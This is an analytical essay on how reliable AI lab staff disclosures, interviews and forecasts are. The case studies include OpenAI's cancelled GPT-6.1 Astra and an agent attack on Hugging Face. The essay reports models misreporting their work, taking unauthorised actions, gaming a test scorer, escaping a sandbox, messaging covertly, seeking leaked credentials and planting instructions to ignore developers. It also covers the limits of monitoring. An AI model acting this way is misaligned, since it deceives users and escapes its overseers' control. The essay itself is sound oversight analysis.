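Anthropic had commercial and political reasons to draw attention to DeepSeek's faults. In the same interview, Amodei called DeepSeek "a new competitor" and possibly the first Chinese company to join the few American ones that can train the strongest models. He argued for tighter export controls and a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. After describing the refusals, Clark asked Congress to stop DeepSeek from getting the computing power to overtake American labs.

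These interests may well have affected which result Amodei chose to mention and how strongly he put it, but they don't make the result false, and the government's figures support it. Concessions are easier to trust, since people seldom invent facts that weaken their own case. Amodei told Schneider that people were "way overreacting" to DeepSeek's releases and that its models were not yet dangerous. Clark disclosed, in a document arguing that American models have better safeguards, that Claude had refused only about half of a set of questions on biological weapons.

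### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. On the evening of 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* story *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had dropped the October release because of concerns its researchers had raised during internal tests.

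Jain told Zeff in an interview that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects and was not reliable enough to release safely. It was more deceptive, and was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

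The model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help, and this may be connected to its faults. Associated Press reporter Beaumont (2026) wrote in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), Jain said the model had improved on "model laziness". A model that is less likely to give up on a hard task may also be more likely to bypass a restriction that blocks it, though Jain does not say in the published remarks that persistence caused the model's faults.

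### Did the news come from a leak or from the interview?

The opening of Zeff's story attributes the test results to the interview with Jain and cites no unnamed source. The Associated Press quoted a statement from Jain within four hours of the story's publication, and several outlets used similar phrases that night, including that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI was evidently ready for the story, but it could have offered the interview either on its own initiative or after someone tipped off the newspaper.

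In both cases the public seems to have first heard the test findings from a named employee speaking on the record. Of the fourteen disclosures in the tally above, this one is the most likely to have come first from a named employee, at least for the findings if not for the decision. If OpenAI arranged the interview, though, researchers can learn little from it about what staff would reveal without permission.

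Other outlets changed the details when they repeated them. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Zeff wrote that it misled users about its own actions, which is a less sinister fault. A model that leaves a failed step out of its report to a user may not be trying to fool the people who test it.

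The reports also disagree about what OpenAI had decided. Zeff called it scrapping the release, and Beaumont called it a delay. Both descriptions are partly right. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says that OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. If the company followed that plan, it cancelled one version and then released another with further training on the same base model.

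### How much worse was the model?

Kanchwala (2026) pointed out in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the *Journal* did not identify the two evaluations on which the model had done worse. OpenAI could have cited public tests for both problems. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on obeying restrictions, with tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it declines to exploit a "honeypot" (a deliberately placed temptation) when a hacking problem is hard. Another section covers deception of users, with one test about coding and another in which the model's search tool is broken.

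OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, offers a starting point for testing whether models stay within scope. It describes a test that the company built after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without production safeguards, went beyond it in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

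A score of zero can't be improved on, so any failure by GPT-6.1 Astra on this test would have counted as a regression. The word "regressed" would fit a model that exceeded its target in 1% of cases, which might be a minor slip that a company chose to take seriously. It would also fit one that did so in 40% of cases, which would undo most of the progress since GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also unclear whether this was one of the tests Jain had in mind.

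There is also reason to treat the zero with caution. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its own findings on GPT-6 Astra. Jackson reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, said it also attacked targets it had described as real.

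Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which had a perfect score of zero on one of OpenAI's tests but a poor record in an outside institute's test. "Worse than GPT-6 Astra" would therefore sound more alarming to someone who knew only OpenAI's result than to someone who knew only the institute's.

### What OpenAI published afterwards

OpenAI's next document with a similar name, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, is about GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model with the same version number as the cancelled one. It has sections on respecting warnings and on deceiving users, and anyone searching for the cancelled model's results could easily mistake Terra's for them.

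OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through its headline findings, which compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra and give no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

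That is close to one of the faults Jain had described seven weeks earlier, which gives her account some support. The support is stronger if the two Astra models share a base, since a weakness in how one version reports its work could easily persist in the next. It also raises a question about OpenAI's standard for releasing models. In September the company held back a model partly because of how it reported its work to users, but in November it released one that was still worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one aspect of that reporting. The remaining fault may have been much smaller, or the problem with unauthorised actions may have been the main reason for the cancellation. Scores for the cancelled model would show which explanation is right.

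OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so no US state law required the company to publish those scores in a transparency report. The public therefore gets less documentation about a model that fails its tests and stays inside the company than about one that passes, although the failures may be more useful to people studying how these systems go wrong.

### Did OpenAI gain from the announcement?

The cancellation hurt OpenAI. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. Jackson describes users promising to switch to Anthropic and signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. This harm counts against the suspicion, which Jackson expected, that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models had become.

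Announcing that it had stopped a launch on safety grounds also helped OpenAI's public image. The company had spent the summer explaining why its agents kept getting into other organisations' systems, and a week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and Sam Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. The admission that the model had failed is still easy to believe, because a company looking for good publicity could have postponed the launch without telling anyone that its product deceived users. The reassuring claim that OpenAI has what Jain called "an extremely high bar" deserves less trust without the scores.

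### A rival's model and one's own

The two disclosures differ most in who else could run the tests. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so CAISI and anyone else with enough computing power could test the model without asking either company. Only OpenAI could decide who tested GPT-6.1 Astra. Later results for its successor can make Jain's account more or less plausible, but checking it directly would require OpenAI to give outsiders the cancelled model or its test records.

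The speakers had opposite incentives, and their wording matched them. Amodei said a competitor's model, DeepSeek, had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", while Jain said OpenAI's own GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". A later researcher might reasonably suspect that Amodei overstated the problem a little and Jain understated it. Clark's description of DeepSeek, that it "rarely refused", is slightly milder than Amodei's, as this would predict, but two cases can't establish a pattern.

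Jain's job also put her closer to the tests. She runs the part of OpenAI responsible for safety systems and was explaining a decision about a specific model, while Amodei was passing on his red team's work during a conversation about trade policy. Her description of the faults should therefore be more reliable than a chief executive's aside. In the published accounts, though, she did not say how large the faults were.

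One sentence would have filled each gap. Amodei could have said how many questions DeepSeek's model was asked, and Jain could have named a test and given both Astra models' scores. OpenAI had already given two percentages when it advertised a good result on its scope test.

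## What have interviews revealed about incidents and security?

Former insiders have used interviews to dispute companies' public accounts of incidents, and at least once they were right. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft initially denied that the test had involved GPT-4 but later confirmed that it had.

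Nearly everything the public knows about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face comes from documents that Hugging Face, OpenAI and two outside research groups published. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed the attack in at least six interviews over the next two months, but mostly added opinions. The most useful details came from Brockman, who said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work and had built a more secure test environment earlier in the year.

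### The Bing test in India

Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became notorious in February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published an exchange in which it called itself Sydney and said it loved him. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the same chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020.

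In a policy document from the same year, Microsoft described the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with OpenAI whose procedures dated from 2021. The board was supposed to review powerful models before their first release, "well ahead of regulation". Microsoft wrote that the two companies had put GPT-4 through this process.

Both statements may be literally true. A test that began in 2020 with earlier models could have moved on to GPT-4 by 2022, and the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after members of the public had already used it. But anyone who read the two statements together would have concluded that Indian users had used only older models and that the board had cleared GPT-4 before outsiders used it, and Kokotajlo contradicted both conclusions.

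Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the *Times* that the tests had not involved GPT-4. The company later reversed itself, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a *New Yorker* investigation. The magazine also found that Microsoft had run the test against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the magazine that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

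Microsoft's confirmation settles which model it used. The evidence that approval was missing is weaker because it comes from people who were at OpenAI or close to it. The *New Yorker* may also have spoken to some of the same people who had informed Kokotajlo. Still, Hilton is a second named witness, and Microsoft had already been wrong about the part of the story that was easier for it to check.

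Kokotajlo's statement was true, though he probably learned of the test from colleagues, since he worked for OpenAI and the test was Microsoft's. By the usual standards his evidence was weak, and Shaw, as Microsoft's official spokesman, should have been better informed. A researcher who treated Shaw's denial as final would have discarded a true statement. Shaw may not have lied, because a spokesman also relies on what others tell him, and someone at Microsoft may have given him the same incomplete history that Semafor received in 2023.

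The information came too late to protect anyone in India, because Kokotajlo spoke more than a year after GPT-4's general release. It was still useful to governments deciding how far to trust voluntary review boards, since Microsoft had offered this board as evidence of its care and then appears to have ignored it in the board's first serious test.

### Did Altman keep his board informed?

OpenAI's directors may also have learned of the India test by accident. According to Madhyamam Online, Tasha McCauley, then a board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

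Helen Toner sat on the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman in November 2023. In May 2024 she said on a podcast that Altman had not told the board before releasing ChatGPT, and that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*).

Toner heard first-hand what Altman told the board. She also had a reason to justify the board's decision to remove him, which had failed when he returned within days. Her claim about ChatGPT is specific enough for board records to confirm or refute. Her claim about safety processes is harder to test without knowing which processes she meant and what Altman said about them.

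Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two members of the new board, defended Altman in *The Economist*, where Toner and McCauley had called for regulation of AI companies. Taylor and Summers wrote that in six months of near-daily contact with OpenAI they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". Those six months began after Altman's return, whereas Toner was describing the years before his removal. Altman also had a strong reason to be candid with the new board, because the previous one had fired him for a lack of candour. Both accounts could therefore be accurate, and the new directors' praise does little to rebut Toner's complaint.

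The India test is the most concrete example supporting her account, but it is unclear whether Altman knew about it. Madhyamam Online also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time. If that includes Altman, his silence at the meeting was innocent. If he was among those at OpenAI who had advised against the test, he withheld something that a board responsible for safety would have wanted to know. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central.

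Later collections of evidence against Altman add less than their length suggests, because articles that quote the same former director are not independent evidence. Nolan (2025) describes *The OpenAI Files*, for which two nonprofit watchdogs gathered legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts of the company's leadership and safety culture. The collection makes the claims easier to find and compare.

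### What the companies published about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran many copies of them as agents, each working on a task without human help. The agents got out of an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. An internal research model did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

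Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026). The entries for 17 July and 5 August come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared internal system |
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet; a team at OpenAI notices this and the messages |
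| 4–8 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared system; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible |
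| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the agents' message board at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

OpenAI found several causes. Training had rewarded some cheating, so the research model had learned to look for ways around a task. The agents rarely gave up, even though 198 of the test's 898 problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other. The agents also picked up goals from one another. One had doubts about attacking an outside company but went ahead after another wrote "GO".

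OpenAI also blamed its own monitoring, which already covered the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used hindsight during its investigation to make the monitor better at spotting the kinds of behaviour seen in this attack. A monitor tuned that way should do well on the same attack but may do less well on a different one.

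METR and Redwood give this account some independent support. Forlini reports that they counted 70,000 messages, 1,200 agents that used the message board, and 700 agents that joined the attack. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and let them talk to staff, but asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The warnings that people at OpenAI missed came earlier, in late May and on 4 and 5 July, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of who saw them and why nobody acted.

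Interviews have also corrected written accounts of incidents. On 21 July OpenAI described models that were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers as honestly obtained. OpenAI added that its own version of the scorer never checked whether answers were honestly obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

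The first post also called the more capable model "pre-release", which suggested that OpenAI planned to release it. A week later OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

Staff first revealed the message board in the Black Hat talk, three weeks before the full report. Although spoken, a prepared talk that an employer has approved is closer to a formal disclosure than to an interview. Forlini noticed that the staff had shown the audience examples of the agents' messages, while the technical report contained none. OpenAI's blog post of the same day quotes some, but anyone who read only the technical report would have missed the most vivid evidence.

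People at other affected companies also talked. The AI Incident Database lists a news report in which an executive said that OpenAI's rogue agent had compromised a customer of a second technology firm. OpenAI's August account, which appears to describe the same event, says an agent took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Employees of an affected company can thus disclose an incident before anyone at the lab does, and they have less reason to protect the lab.

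### What Brockman said in the first week

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Brockman avoided journalists' questions about the attack at a round table, according to Fortune (2026). He gave the magazine's editor-in-chief a one-to-one interview the same day. When asked what had surprised him most, he said such moments were "less about the specific incident and more about the general level of capability" of the models (Shontell, 2026, *What it's like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup*).

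The later record does not fit that answer well. The models' abilities certainly mattered, since weaker ones could not have got out. But the August report also describes failures specific to OpenAI, which had left its monitoring off and restarted the tests a few days after the agents brought down an internal system. Someone who read only the interview might have concluded that any company with such capable models would have had the same problem.

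Brockman may not have known better. OpenAI had learned only three days earlier that its models were responsible, and he told Shontell that he didn't want to add much to the company's post while the investigation continued. That was probably wise, because the post turned out to be wrong about the agents' motive. Executives interviewed that early can't say much beyond the official statement without risking further errors.

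Brockman did draw one lesson for the industry, that OpenAI needed to make its models more accessible to defenders. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack data, so it used a downloadable model instead. Brockman said this "really stood out". The problem is real, since Hugging Face had described it in its first notice, but wider access would also bring OpenAI more customers.

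Senior guests sometimes know less about an incident than their staff do. The team that noticed the agents' messages in late May evidently did not make the messages' importance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage. If a podcast host had asked Altman or Brockman in June whether the company's agents were communicating in secret, either might honestly have said no. Few hosts would have thought to invite the researchers who could have answered correctly.

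### What did OpenAI pause?

Altman said more on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, where he called the attack "an extremely sci-fi cyber incident" and the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", according to Forkast. He also said that OpenAI might have to slow AI development to give society time to prepare. In 2023 he had criticised an open letter calling for a pause, saying it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

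It was hard to tell from the coverage what Altman had paused at his own company. Forkast reported that OpenAI had stopped training the model that broke out. Altman told Alex Heath that the company had slowed parts of its most advanced research and delayed a major reinforcement learning run (Sources, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*). ThePrint described frozen experiments and a paused training run. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some aspects of training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

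OpenAI's documents describe three separate measures. It shut down the research model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access to it. It temporarily stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, with no end date, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. This last measure was probably the most costly, and it was still in force on 26 August. Someone told only that OpenAI had "paused training" could have taken that to mean any of the three.

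The interviews are more useful for understanding motives, although nobody can check what people say about them. Altman told Heath that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". ThePrint points out that OpenAI made these decisions while preparing to sell shares to the public. Delaying a new model at such a time is expensive, which suggests the concern was genuine. But future shareholders would also want to hear that the company had the problem under control.

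Altman emphasized the Hugging Face attack differently in two interviews. *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026) reported that in early September he would not base his case for caution on the attack alone, and preferred to point to the speed of progress and to models that were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Less than two weeks later he described the attack as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). The two remarks are compatible, but quoting only one would mislead readers about how much weight he put on the attack.

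Altman also made a prediction to Axios that outsiders could check. He suspected that OpenAI would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Before the end of the month, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in safety tests. This matched his prediction, but one cancelled release is a small sample, and Altman had some control over the outcome.

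### The sandbox that Brockman mentioned

The technology newsletter Stratechery interviewed Greg Brockman shortly before GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recommended that every company treat its own security as an emergency. He said OpenAI had assigned 25% of its production engineers to security and had used Astra to find weaknesses in its systems and help repair them.

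The interviewer replied that this was "all great and fine", but that OpenAI hadn't seemed particularly concerned about cybersecurity before the attack. The interviewer argued that OpenAI knew what was coming, because in February it had announced a programme to give defenders early access to its hacking tools. The interviewer asked why it hadn't used those tools to test its own sandbox, the isolated environment in which its models ran.

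Brockman first defended the company, saying that there had been a sandbox and that the models had been very creative in getting out of it. He argued that a search for weaknesses would have achieved less with earlier models because they were much less capable. But he allowed that "a couple of months ago could have also been the time". He made this mild concession only after the interviewer had pressed him several times, but it was closer to OpenAI's own findings than his answer in July had been.

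He added that early in 2026, OpenAI had expected models with strong hacking skills and had asked some of its best engineers to design a sandbox from scratch, as secure as one could be on cloud infrastructure. He said the company then built it.

He did not say whether the July tests had used it. If they had, the models had escaped from the best containment OpenAI's engineers could build, which would be alarming for every lab. If they hadn't, OpenAI had been testing its models' most dangerous abilities in a weaker environment while a stronger one was available. OpenAI's August account says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox that failed, which could describe either environment. It also says OpenAI is now building "more isolated sandboxes", but doesn't mention an earlier project to do so.

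The interviewer could have settled this with one more question, but instead asked whether Brockman would ever again spend 24 hours writing code. Even a well-prepared interviewer can miss a follow-up like this, because they have to notice during the conversation that an answer raises a new problem.

The 25% figure has a similar weakness. Brockman did not say how many production engineers OpenAI has or how long the reassigned ones would stay on the job, so the size of the commitment is unclear. His figure is still more informative than OpenAI's August post, in which the company said only that it "redirected staff" to security, safety and alignment. The interview may not have been where the figure first appeared, since Brockman also said that OpenAI was by then discussing the reassignment publicly.

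The description of Altman's late October interview with John Collison, the co-founder of the payments company Stripe, calls sandboxing superhuman models "an unsolved safety dilemma" (Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). The phrase may be the producers' rather than Altman's. If it reflects what he said, it is a useful admission, because OpenAI had been telling the public about its improved sandboxes for the previous two months.

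Collison also asked about a cause that the official account largely passes over. He suggested that models had become good at hacking partly because labs had trained them to do it, and asked whether that had been a mistake. Altman's answer was less direct than the question deserved. He acknowledged that people might fairly wonder who had asked for such models, then turned to how badly the industry had explained why the technology's benefits were worth its risks.

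### Six more incidents

On 16 September, the day after Fortune published its interview with Altman, OpenAI disclosed six further cases of misbehaviour by its models. Altman had told the magazine that AI companies should be more open about serious accidents. He was probably describing a plan already under way, since OpenAI had promised new disclosure rules earlier that month. Fried and Sabin describe the six cases.

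| Behaviour | What happened |
|---|---|
| Instructions to itself | An unreleased model in the Astra family added instructions to its own working summaries, including to ignore developers' messages; OpenAI found 27 such summaries |
| Hidden mistakes | During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal errors and invented missing historical data |
| Search for credentials | A model looked online for access keys that other people had leaked, then made up earnings figures when it could not get the real ones |
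| Uploads without permission | Models put data and an image on public file-sharing sites in October and January without asking the user |
| Secret messages | Models used an internal OpenAI system to exchange requests and answers between separate training tasks |
| Shared workbook | Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites, despite instructions to use only local files |

The earliest case dates from October 2025, about eleven months before the public learned of it. None of the cases caused nearly as much damage as the Hugging Face attack, and several would look trivial alone. For example, an agent that uploads a picture to a public site to search for similar ones may be doing its job carelessly. The cases are more worrying together, because the agents in the attack also sent messages through an internal system and used credentials that did not belong to them.

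The six cases also resemble the deception and unauthorised actions that Saachi Jain described twelve days later, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone who had read them closely would have found her account less surprising.

Kai Chen's explanation to Axios was more balanced than Brockman's in July, because it blamed OpenAI's own practices as well as the speed of progress. OpenAI also told Axios that it had lacked sufficient security controls to catch such behaviour. That is consistent with the August report and with the view, which Fried and Sabin attribute to many security experts, that basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents.

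Chen's interview came eight weeks after Brockman's, when OpenAI had finished its investigation and published the unflattering parts. By then a frank answer carried little risk for the company. Timing limits what interviews can contribute after an incident. In the first days staff know too little or aren't allowed to talk, and by the time they can speak freely, much of what they know has already been published.

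### Who could steal the models?

These incidents involved models getting out of control. Another danger is that someone steals a model. A foreign state that copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not take the copy back.

OpenAI's leaders addressed the theft of model weights only indirectly in their interviews about the attack. Brockman told Stratechery about what OpenAI calls the "Defender's Window", the period in which defenders can use new hacking abilities before attackers have them. He wants those abilities to spread eventually, because he doesn't think a few labs should keep them forever. But the period lasts only while attackers lack a comparable model, and a theft of weights could end it immediately. Brockman didn't explain how OpenAI would prevent such a theft, and the interviewer didn't ask.

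The written record is a little more specific. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and promised tighter control over access to weights in general. It did not say in its August post what kind of attacker these controls should stop. Keeping out a curious employee is much easier than keeping out a determined intelligence agency, so the promised improvement could be modest or very large.

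The attack showed that outsiders are not the only threat. The agents gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI stated in that post that customer data and products were unaffected, but this assurance did not mention model weights. The cluster may not have held any, since it was used to run the virtual computers on which models are tested, but a one-line statement would have removed the doubt.

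Two events in October 2026 led the labs to make more direct statements about model weights. On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer later pleaded not guilty. The security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under twelve hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the intrusion had not exposed model weights, according to eSecurity Planet, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

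Brockman described moving engineers to security and searching code for weaknesses. Those measures would do little against a hidden microphone and would only partly help against an intruder who comes in through a supplier. Both events show routes of attack that the interviews had not covered, though neither shows that a lab failed to protect its weights.

California's law does not require a lab to report a theft of weights unless someone is hurt. In both October cases, the assurance that the weights were safe came from the company itself, which would have had to admit any loss.

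## How consistent and how accurate are staff forecasts of powerful AI?

Forecasts that name both a date and a recognisable ability have mostly been right, but few of them can be checked so far. Of the seventeen forecasts in the table below, five have an outcome. Four came true on time or early, and in the fifth the speaker expected change too soon. Another seven have deadlines that have not passed, and the other five are too vague to score.

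Most of the vague forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term OpenAI's leaders disagree about. Sam Altman called it an "irrelevant marketing term" days before Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached it.

### Seventeen forecasts

The table covers seventeen spoken forecasts by leaders and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, taken from interviews, public question sessions and press briefings. Altman made twelve of them.

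| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Year named | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A model that seems like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation | 2025–2026 | Met |
| October 2023 | Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | AGI, with 50% probability | 2028 | Open |
| December 2024 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI sooner than most people think | None | Can't be scored |
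| January 2025 | Altman | AGI | Before 2029 | Open |
| February 2025 | Amodei | Critical period in the US–China contest over AI | 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030 | Open |
| April 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | 2030–2035 | Open |
| June 2025 | Altman | "Unimaginable" superintelligence | 2035–2045 | Open |
| September 2025 | Altman | Models that do things people can't | By 2030 | Met early, at least in mathematics |
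| October 2025 | Altman | AI "research intern" | 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Altman | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
| 2025 | Altman | AI-assisted scientific discovery | 2026 | Arrived early, in late 2025 |
| February 2026 | Altman | AGI "pretty close", superintelligence a few years away | None | Can't be scored |
| July 2026 | Altman | AGI very close | None | Can't be scored |
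| July 2026 | Altman | Robots that ordinary people can instruct | 2028–2029 | Open |
| August 2026, recalling 2023 | Altman | Rapid upheaval in the software industry after GPT-4 | None | Too early, by his own account |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra may mark the arrival of AGI | 2026 | Can't be scored |
| December 2026 | Altman | Humanity "on the eve of the singularity" | None | Can't be scored |

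Amodei and Legg made the two 2023 forecasts on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a show of long technical interviews. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave his on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*.

The scores are generous. Amodei's 2023 forecast was about how a model comes across in conversation, which is an easier standard than doing a person's job. Altman's September 2025 forecast is even easier to meet if read literally, because chess programs had for decades done something people can't. He clearly meant something broader, but he did not say how broad.

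### Has Altman changed his mind?

Altman's dates for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, seem to vary widely. Fortune (2025) quoted him as writing that it was possible in "a few thousand days", or between about 2030 and 2038 if "a few" means two to five. In June 2025 he told Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, that everyone would have "unimaginable super intelligence" in 10 or 20 years, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that three months later he expected models by 2030 that could do things people can't. At a summit in India in February 2026, he put superintelligence only a few years away, according to the interview site Stellar Moments.

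These statements don't contradict one another, because they describe different levels of ability. A model that can solve a problem no human has solved is less capable than an unimaginable intelligence that everybody owns. But for the same reason, the statements can't be combined into one forecast. If a researcher plotted the four dates on a chart, Altman's timeline would appear to lengthen and then shorten by a decade within a few months, only because he was forecasting different things.

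His remarks on the singularity are harder to reconcile. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. In July 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Altman believed it had arrived, and cited an expert who said the attack on Hugging Face did not prove that it had. In December, Altman told the podcast of the venture capital firm a16z that humanity was "on the eve of" it. These remarks contradict each other, so he was probably using the word loosely both times. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) points out that the singularity has no agreed, measurable threshold.

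Altman was more open about his uncertainty elsewhere in the December interview. He said it was hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly much smarter models would achieve things, and whether that meant "a thousand years or a hundred years or something else".

Republished articles can also make a speaker look more consistent than he is. In June 2026, *Fortune* republished its September 2025 story about Altman's 2030 forecast as *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anyone collecting forecasts by publication date would conclude that Altman had kept to 2030 for nine months, although he had made the forecast only once.

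### Two interviews that reached many readers in Chinese

Two podcast interviews that Altman gave in the summer of 2026 seem to conflict. On 28 July he said AGI was very close. On 23 August he said that he had misjudged how fast AI would change things and that everyone's timelines had been too aggressive. Detailed accounts of both interviews circulated in Chinese and are worth checking against the recordings.

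In the July interview, with Patrick O'Shaughnessy on Invest Like the Best, Altman said that GPT-5.6 had made it hard for him to name things the model couldn't do. He still saw two gaps before real AGI, since models could not learn continuously as they worked or carry out complex physical tasks on their own. He did not expect closing them to take long. These remarks come from a translated transcript that the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published with 龙's article *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

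The translation is good enough to establish what Altman meant but not to quote him. At one point it runs the host's question into Altman's answer, so Altman appears to ask himself for the early story of OpenAI's computing deals. Its timestamps are also a minute or more earlier than those on the English page.

The August interview was David Senra's *Sam Altman on Building OpenAI & Betting on the Impossible*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) is a Chinese translation of it. According to its headline, Altman thought people had overestimated how fast AI changes the world. Sina's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) has a similar headline and credits Huxiu for the text, so the two pages are a single source.

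Altman said AI had changed the economy more slowly than he expected. He was not pushing back his date for AGI, though the headlines could suggest he was. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he expected new companies to displace much of the software industry quickly. Instead, people kept buying from the same suppliers and working in the same ways. Altman said that he himself has Codex but still clicks through his email and copies text between chat apps, as he has for twenty years. He was somewhat glad of the delay because it would make the transition smoother.

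The July and August statements are therefore compatible, since models can approach general ability while most offices keep working as before. The August admission is harder to reconcile with another of Altman's July remarks, that revenue across the AI industry had grown faster than anyone expected. Both could be true if customers were buying a lot of AI while keeping the software they already had.

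The distinction matters for safety because many dangers depend on what a model can do, whether or not ordinary companies use it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy gave no protection.
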